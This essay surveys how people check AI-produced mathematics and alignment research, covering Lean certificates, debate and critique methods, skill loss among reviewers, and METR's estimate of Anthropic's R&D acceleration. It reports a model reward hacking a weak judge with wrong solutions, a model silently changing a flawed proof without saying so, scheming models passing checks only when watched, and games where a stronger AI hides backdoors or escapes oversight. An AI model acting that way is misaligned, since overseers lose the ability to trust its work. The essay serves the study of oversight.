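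A proof checker can verify a result even when nobody understands the argument. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. Mathematicians normally check a proof by understanding it, so this changes what a person needs to do.

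The person's job is now to read the theorem's statement. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the theorem fits in one sentence: for any whole number *n* above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, a reader can skip it, as long as the theorem is stated correctly in Lean.

It is easy to make small mistakes when stating a theorem in Lean. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof will then succeed.

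Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made such a mistake in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the equation with a subtraction that must equal zero. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one also gives zero, so the statement in effect required only that the two primes add up to no more than the target. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even number from 6 upwards. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because it did prove the statement as written. Trying a statement on simple cases with known answers is a good habit because it can expose such mistakes. Here, anyone who tried 20 would have seen that the statement accepts 3 and 3, which don't add up to 20.

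Honest mistakes of this kind were common until recently. Zhang and colleagues asked an agent built on GPT-5.2 to translate 227 textbook statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87% of the translations as valid code, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 24% of the 227 had the wrong meaning. This happened partly because the agent kept revising until its code compiled. With access to Lean's error messages, the agent produced many more translations that compiled, but nearly half of the extra ones failed the check on meaning.

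Newer models are much better. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the valid translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review found real errors in only four, or roughly 1% of everything the two models translated. The reviewers were themselves AI models, one of them Opus 5.5, though their verdicts had matched human ones well on earlier cases. Textbook statements are also easier to translate than research-level ones, which may depend on definitions that nobody has yet added to Lean's standard library.

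Some theorem statements take a lot of work to read. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to the Xena Project, the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the project's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, because a wrongly defined group would probably have made the theorem false. This evidence is reasonable, but weaker than the kernel's guarantee about the proof itself.

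People can also misread what a Lean file covers. Of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, the Xena Project counted about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. In some cases the code proves only an intermediate result. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, describes a similar check of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. The site's writers fixed the errors by correcting the pages.

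### The written argument and its importance

A Lean proof can also be correct when the written proof beside it is not. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change. A reader who took the successful check as support for the written proof would have accepted the wrong factorization.

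Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean establishes the theorem. The difference matters only to someone who wants more than the truth of the theorem, such as a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma in another proof, because Lean has not checked that lemma.

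Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is worth having. Lean checks a proof of a trivial fact about even numbers the same way it checks a proof of VP ≠ VNP. When someone asked Aaronson what the VP ≠ VNP result implied for the more famous conjecture P ≠ NP, he raised his confidence in it from 95% to 96%. That change reflects a judgment about how closely the two problems are related, and experts could reasonably disagree with it.

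A result from the same day shows how people and AI systems can divide this work. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in direct proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. The previous best algorithm was already so close to this speed that the difference would not be noticeable on any practical network, so the result matters almost entirely for theory, and its importance would not be clear from running times alone.

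Aaronson quotes Khanna, Putterman and Song as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra), with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The three carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. This is their own account of one project, but they had little reason to understate their contribution.

Their account also leaves out earlier human work. The problem was already famous, and people had defined it exactly and agreed on a measure of success, so nobody had to decide whether it was worth solving or what would count as a solution. For most questions in AI research, someone still has to make those decisions. Checking the result also took expertise, because a reader has to know the field to recognise a gap in a plausible argument.

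*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, cited the result before the end of the month. Its authors had used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra for some of their proofs, and they published Lean files so that others could check the proofs. Researchers can use a new paper in their own work within days, so a mistake that its authors miss can spread just as quickly.

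## Checking work that people struggle to follow, and keeping the skill to do so

A reviewer can miss a serious error because the work is beyond them, or because they have stopped practising the skills needed to spot it. A researcher who never learned the mathematics behind an agent's argument can't judge it, however carefully they read. An engineer who hasn't written code for a year may overlook a bug they would once have seen immediately.

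The two problems need different remedies, which can conflict. People checking work beyond their ability need help, and most of the available help comes from other AI systems. But people who are out of practice need to do more of the work themselves, and they get no practice when an AI system does the checking for them.

A company can find out which problem it has by planting errors in some of the agents' work and giving that work both to its usual reviewers and to people who still do similar work by hand. If only the people who work by hand find the errors, the usual reviewers are probably out of practice. If hardly anyone finds them, the work is probably too hard to check unaided.

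### Critiques written by AI

Scalable oversight offers several ways to help people check work that is too hard for them to check unaided. Suppose an agent reports that a training method makes a model more honest, and supports the claim with forty experiments and several thousand lines of code. A safety researcher has one afternoon to decide whether to believe it.

The researcher could ask a second model for a critique, which might include the claim that some test questions also appear in the training data. The researcher can check that claim in ten minutes, while finding the problem without help might have taken days. This approach assumes that flaws are much easier to recognise than to find, and that the critic finds the ones that matter.

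Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Such a reviewer's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms it raises, because people stop reading reviews that are usually wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code in earlier studies, but the critics sometimes invented problems.

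Elasky and colleagues ran experiments on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of it (the critic) agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models they tried, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over a baseline in which only the proposer argued for its answer. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong ones. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

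Gemini 3 Flash was one of the judges that benefited, even though it could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself and the model it judged solved 62.5%.

In the other two pairings, the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking once it had a critique to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest measuring whether a critic outperforms the reviewer, and whether the reviewer checks the critic's claims, before relying on it.

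People also tend to accept what a model suggests. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two best answers to questions the model was unsure about. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) discusses two possible remedies. One is to show people the evidence without the model's verdict, which led to more appropriate reliance in an earlier experiment. The other is to ask for their judgment before they see any advice. The paper also warns against sending people only the cases a model is unsure about, because they would then never see its confident mistakes.

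### Debate between models

A critique gives the researcher one more opinion to assess. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers:

1. One model argues that the new training method makes models more honest, and the other argues that it doesn't.
2. Each attacks the weakest point in the other's case.
3. Ideally, the dispute narrows to something the researcher can check, such as whether one set of test questions was really new to the model.
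4. The researcher picks a winner. If the debate is part of training, the winner also receives the reward.

The method assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one, at least in front of this judge. It fails if the judge has biases that a debater can exploit, or if the two models cooperate to mislead the judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people in five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known technologies, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned.

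| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people | Debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped people, but the comparison with the adviser is weaker than it looks because the people who read debates started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The two groups finished only nine points apart. Guessing would give 50%, so a judge who is right 58% of the time is still a poor safeguard. Results for AI judges were mixed, and Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance.

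When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, members of a correct minority gave up their answer more often than members of a mistaken minority switched to the right one. In diverse panels, the reverse was true. A company that uses several reviewers should therefore choose people with different backgrounds and collect their answers before they talk.

Debate may be more useful for training models than for checking individual results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and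 stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that result and the judge-only peak.

The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a team working on a problem without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then.

However, Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to at most 150 words per critique. In early trials, it had written longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit solved this, but some flaws in a research project take more than 150 words to explain.

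### Splitting a question into parts

The researcher could also split the question into whether the code did what the report describes, whether the test questions were new to the model, and whether the honesty test measures honesty. AI systems can help to answer each part, and someone then combines the answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises a 2018 proposal called iterated amplification, in which the combined answers are used to train an AI system on the harder question.

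This assumes that the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and that people know how to combine them. In the example, the researcher can settle the questions about the code and the test data fairly easily, but whether the test measures honesty may be as hard to judge as the original question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* accepts that splitting helps whenever each part is easier than the whole, but doubts that existing methods can combine the parts of a safety assessment, because the parts' uncertainties are related.

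Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Its AI agents write ten papers on the question. Every paper will be reassuring if the model is safe, but each has a 50% chance of being reassuring if the model is scheming. If all ten are reassuring and the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

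But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that would make them reassuring whatever the model was like. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. A reviewer could check each paper competently and still approve the model with far too much confidence, because the mistake is in treating the papers as independent evidence.

### A weaker model supervising a stronger one

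In weak-to-strong supervision, people accept that their judgments will contain errors and try to train a stronger model to learn what they meant without copying the mistakes. This assumes that the stronger model already has the relevant knowledge and can distinguish the supervisor's errors from the intended pattern. Random errors are fairly easy to ignore, but if people consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the model may learn that preference.

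Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, in which agents closed 97% of the performance gap, also provides some evidence on whether people can follow such work. Wen and colleagues worried that the agents would pile up tricks, making their methods harder to replicate on other datasets or models. The methods became more complex early on, but their complexity then levelled off while scores kept rising. Wen and colleagues found most of the ideas simple and intuitive, and they called only a few alien.

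Wen and colleagues could measure success because they had the correct answers. They hope that a general solution would carry over to problems without a score. People would have to trust that the method still worked there, because they could not check.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the limits of such methods. They had language models of the time play four games in which one model tried to defeat the oversight of another. In one, the stronger model hid a backdoor in a program and the overseer had to find it. In another, a simulated AI tried to escape from a company. The other two were a debate and the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden killer.

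"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. It then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the strongest model was 400 points above the first overseer on a general measure of ability. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. They were lower still for stronger systems.

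The estimates allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, and three steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time.

AI companies have long since replaced the models in these games, so the differences between the games are now more useful than the percentages. In the debates, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. In the backdoor game, greater capability helped the attackers more than the overseers. A company can therefore improve its chances of successful oversight by choosing a method that favours the overseer, as well as by keeping the gap in ability small.

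### Why alignment research is harder to check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes three kinds of research by how people can evaluate them. Some research tries to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy. Normal science, as he calls it, involves more interpretation, but experiments and mathematics keep correcting it. In conceptual research, people mostly have to think and argue, and may never find out who was right. Alignment research includes all three. For example, the ten failures that Chen and colleagues gave their agents already had benchmarks, while an argument that a future model will behave well in a situation nobody can safely create is closer to philosophy.

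Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want, for example by running the code a model writes. Alignment researchers can't release a dangerous model to see whether it causes a disaster, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the dangerous model. Alignment mistakes are also harder to recover from, because a company can usually retry a failed training run but may not get a second chance after trusting a flawed safety case.

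*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives two further reasons why AI-written alignment research may be harder to check than human work. When developers train agents on people's approval, the errors that survive tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as revealing to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py".

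In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, commenters raised several objections to Carlsmith's categories. One thought they distracted from what matters, which is whether progress is easy or hard to verify. Carlsmith agreed that this is what ultimately matters, but replied that experiments and formal methods are among the main things that make verification easy.

Another commenter argued that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. Two experiments can give different but repeatable times for how long the brain takes to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, because one of them isn't measuring what the researchers think it is. Repeating the experiments would never reveal this. Carlsmith replied that the categories depend on how people can check an idea once they have it, and that an experiment could probably check the idea in this case.

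The commenter's next point, which is harder to answer, is that people can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper lacks a particular idea, but can't check its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith suggested that capabilities research has the same problem, since an AI asked for a better model design might also fail to suggest the best one. But a company can make good use of a design that isn't the best, whereas a safety case that leaves out one important danger may be wrong.

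### Judging the output or trusting the process

When people can't judge work directly, they can look at who produced it and how. Carlsmith gives the example of a textbook on string theory. A reader can evaluate the output by working through the claims, or evaluate the process by checking the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgments use both. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but not bugs that an employee deliberately hid, so the review is more reassuring when the manager also has good reason to think the employee is honest.

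Critiques, debate and splitting questions into parts all help people judge AI output, but Carlsmith thinks they have limits. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new string theory research, even if they split the work into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate it.

Judging the process means finding out how a model behaves when nobody can check its work. Researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it does well on harder ones that they can still mark. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on problems they can't mark. But a scheming model could pass this test by doing honest work whenever it expected people to check. Researchers can also examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception.

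Carlsmith's plan starts with the alignment research that experiments can test. AI systems would do much of it, including experiments on oversight itself. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reach them. Methods that passed such tests would help people check conceptual research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this could produce AI researchers as good as the best human ones.

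*Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises a problem with training AI on tasks people can check in the hope that it will do well on tasks they can't. Suppose developers train an agent to predict the results of honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing, and nobody can discover this without a better test. This approach is therefore most convincing where researchers will eventually learn the right answer, as in string theory. They may have to rely on judgment for arguments about future models.

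Another objection in the discussion was that if people still have to check the research, it isn't really automated and won't be fast enough. Carlsmith replied that people could review the research while it continued and step in only when they saw a problem. That would keep the research fast, but it relies on people noticing problems in work they no longer do.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

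The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty with this role in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". She was writing about industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong.

Designers often saw operators as unreliable and automated as much of their work as possible. The operators kept the tasks nobody knew how to automate and the job of catching the system's failures. Taking over from the system requires more skill than routine operation, because it is generally needed when something unusual has happened. But operators who only watch lose that skill, and they lack the detailed sense of the plant's current state that comes from controlling it. They also struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

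Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience. The most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job.

Reviewing research should be easier in some ways than running a plant. Reviewers seldom have to act within seconds, and Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave much fuller records than people do. But Chan and colleagues also expect researchers who do less hands-on work to lose the detailed knowledge of code and systems they need to spot errors. One Anthropic employee told the company that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

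People can miss errors even while they are using an agent themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that were easy to overlook. Those who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. The study did not follow people over time, so it can't show a loss of skill.

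### Evidence on learning and losing skill

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised trial of how AI assistance affects learning, which Anthropic published in January 2026. Fifty-two programmers, most of them junior, completed tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding bugs. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

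People who asked the assistant to explain ideas or code tended to score much better on the quiz than those who had it write everything. But the groups were small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so keener learners may simply have asked more questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted.

That trial concerned skills people had not yet learned, but there is also evidence from medicine on the loss of existing skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients might explain some of the drop. But the doctors were experienced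 specialists, and the drop appeared within months.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined the expertise people need to direct agents, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Another Claude model rated each person's expertise in the task, not their job or general ability. So an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce.

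Novices reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Working in software made much less difference. People in software jobs reached a verified success in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for people in other jobs.

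A working knowledge of the subject therefore seems to be enough to get most of the benefit of an agent. But the effect of expertise may be smaller than the ratings suggest, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a person whose session goes badly may look less expert. The study also measured how well people directed agents, not how well they checked the agents' work. A session could count as a verified success if the program passed its tests, even if the program had a hidden defect. Finding that defect may require the deeper knowledge that made little difference to success in this study.

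### Training new researchers

Agents now do much of the work that new researchers used to learn from, including most of the set tasks that junior staff at Anthropic start with. People still need the judgment this work helped them develop. For example, researchers who have traced many strange results back to their causes have a good idea of which new results to distrust.

New researchers also learn from asking colleagues for help. One Anthropic employee said that colleagues used to rely on each other for small favours, such as getting a script to run, and called each request to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". A junior researcher who asks Claude may get a faster answer, but doesn't see how an experienced colleague would have approached the problem.

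A company may not notice the loss of this skill for years, because its current reviewers learned it before agents took over. It also has limited incentive to prevent the loss, since a researcher it pays to train can leave for a competitor.

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) recommend that early-career researchers do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they are competent. These parts include choosing questions, running experiments, diagnosing errors and interpreting results. Senior colleagues would decide when each researcher was ready to use AI more. Heidari and Mohseni justify this partly by treating human understanding as an aim of science in itself, but a company that only wants competent reviewers also has reason to consider the approach.

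Such a rule is hard to enforce on people working alone. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore limit it to courses and supervised training, where a supervisor can see how people do the work. Elsewhere, they would test whether people can explain and defend their work without AI on existing occasions such as examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers.

It's less clear which skills are worth the effort. The Claude Code sessions suggest that someone can direct an agent well without much programming background, so a company could waste months teaching people to write code when they will never need to. It should concentrate on the skills that help people find errors. Debugging is a good candidate, given the results of the Anthropic trial, while formatting charts probably isn't.

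AI could also make some training faster. A trainee could study the first half of an old project, decide whether to trust the early results, and then see what happened. They could work through dozens of these cases in the time one real project takes. But they would be learning from other people's mistakes, and might remember them less well than their own.

### Practices that preserve skill, and their costs

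Bainbridge suggested that experienced operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that wasn't possible. A research team could have each person work without AI for one day a fortnight. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce four times as much. At that rate, working without AI one day in ten would reduce a person's output by 7.5%. Anthropic thinks the true gain from AI is somewhat smaller, in which case the reduction would be smaller too.

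Reviewers can also write down their own judgment before they read an AI critique. This gives them practice and makes it harder for the critique to anchor their opinion. The team can then compare the two and see what each missed. Writing a judgment first takes longer, however, and reviewers under pressure may write something perfunctory to get to the critique. A team could limit the extra time by requiring this step only for a random tenth of routine reviews and for every result that will influence a decision to train or release a model.

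Repeating a sample of the agents' experiments by hand is slower still. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI do most replication, but they consider doing it by hand valuable training for new researchers. Manual replication would make most sense for small experiments whose results other work depends on, because the team would get a useful check as well as the practice.

A company can find out whether any of this works by continuing to plant errors. Someone has to invent realistic errors, record them and remove them afterwards, and reviewers may learn to recognise their author's style. But the company would know what share of the planted errors its reviewers catch, with and without AI help, and whether that share is falling. If people who spend a day a fortnight working without AI catch no more errors than people who don't, the company can stop paying for those days and try something else.

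## How much work people can direct and check

Even reviewers who have kept their skills have limited time. If agents produce ten times as much code and people read at the same speed, either reviews fall behind or much of the code goes unread.

### Amdahl's law and human review

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a program helps less than people expect, because the rest takes as long as it did before. If *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets, the whole speeds up by:

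1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a project needs 95 hours of coding and experiments and five hours of human review, agents that do the first part ten times faster cut it to 9.5 hours. Review still takes five hours, so the whole project takes 14.5 hours instead of 100, about 6.9 times faster. Even if the agents finished instantly, the five hours of review would remain, so the project could be at most 20 times faster. If review had taken 20 of the original 100 hours, the limit would be five times faster.

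The formula assumes that the amount of remaining work stays the same. Agents' code may take longer to review, because nobody on the team wrote it. If review grows from five hours to ten, the speedup from agents that work ten times as fast falls from 6.9 to 5.1, and the upper limit falls from 20 to 10.

A company can also escape the limit by reviewing less. The formula includes only time, so a team that halves its review time looks faster whether it found a better way to check or just checks less.

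### Where review is already the bottleneck

After the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need eight hours a day to keep up at the same reading speed. The rise overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read the less useful code too. Anthropic's automated reviewer helps, but in the company's own test it would have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents.

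*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from an ordinary software company. The study covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

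| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comments. If the shares and the volume start from roughly the same months, about nine times as many pull requests now go through each month with no human review.

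The company reached its target in the tenth month, so review was not the bottleneck that Amdahl's law might suggest, mainly because the company had moved review to machines. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring. But fewer people were checking the changes, so more faults may have gone unnoticed and never been reversed.

Developers chose when to start using AI, so He et al. can't determine exactly how much of the increase AI caused. Their cautious estimate is a 1.46-fold gain for each developer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged people to use them, so other firms may gain less.

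Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it.

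AI reviewers have not removed the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. Those who used it did not have less trouble with volume, perhaps because heavy loads led them to adopt it. AI reviews also need checking, and 89% of respondents checked whether the AI's comments were valid.

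Automatic tests are a poor substitute for human review. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' solutions that passed the tests in a standard set of programming tasks taken from their projects.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The amount of code per engineer is a poor measure of how fast the models improve. METR tried to measure that speed from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models, though METR did not ask to use those models.

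METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

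The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

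Public models alone would give a weaker result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once recent internal models were included. Outsiders who watch only product launches therefore see the acceleration late, if at all.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now tried far more of them.

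Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. That check would have shown whether safety research was losing ground to capabilities research, as Chan and colleagues fear.

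The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public account was less alarming than its private one. In August the company told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR told readers that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR added that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

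In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calls the redactions irresponsible and doubts that much can be learned about real research from benchmarks. OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI completes inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, estimates of this time based on benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

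Naam's comparison makes it harder to infer from a benchmark score how much faster researchers can work. It doesn't show that METR's ratio is wrong, because models could be much weaker at messy work than at benchmarks and still be improving twice as fast. METR limits its finding to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's progress has probably accelerated, but we can't tell from the public evidence alone whether the acceleration is modest or very large.

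### From a doubled pace to tenfold faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, drew a much stronger conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers perhaps ten times faster. The argument has five steps:

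1. AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. This assumes that METR's central estimate is right and that AI caused most of the change.

2. Better methods must then be arriving more than twice as fast. Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find ways to get more from the same compute. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so better methods have to account for the whole acceleration. If they used to supply two thirds of progress, they must now arrive 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If they supplied half, the figure is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and how much of it comes from AI.

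3. Researchers must have sped up by the square of that figure. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and combine in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. If compute stays on its old trend, discovering methods twice as fast takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine.

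4. The speedup must be larger still by now. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to add more and more labour just to keep the new pace. Cotra puts the current figure at about ten, but calls it very uncertain.

5. Anthropic's staff give a similar number. In informal polls they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

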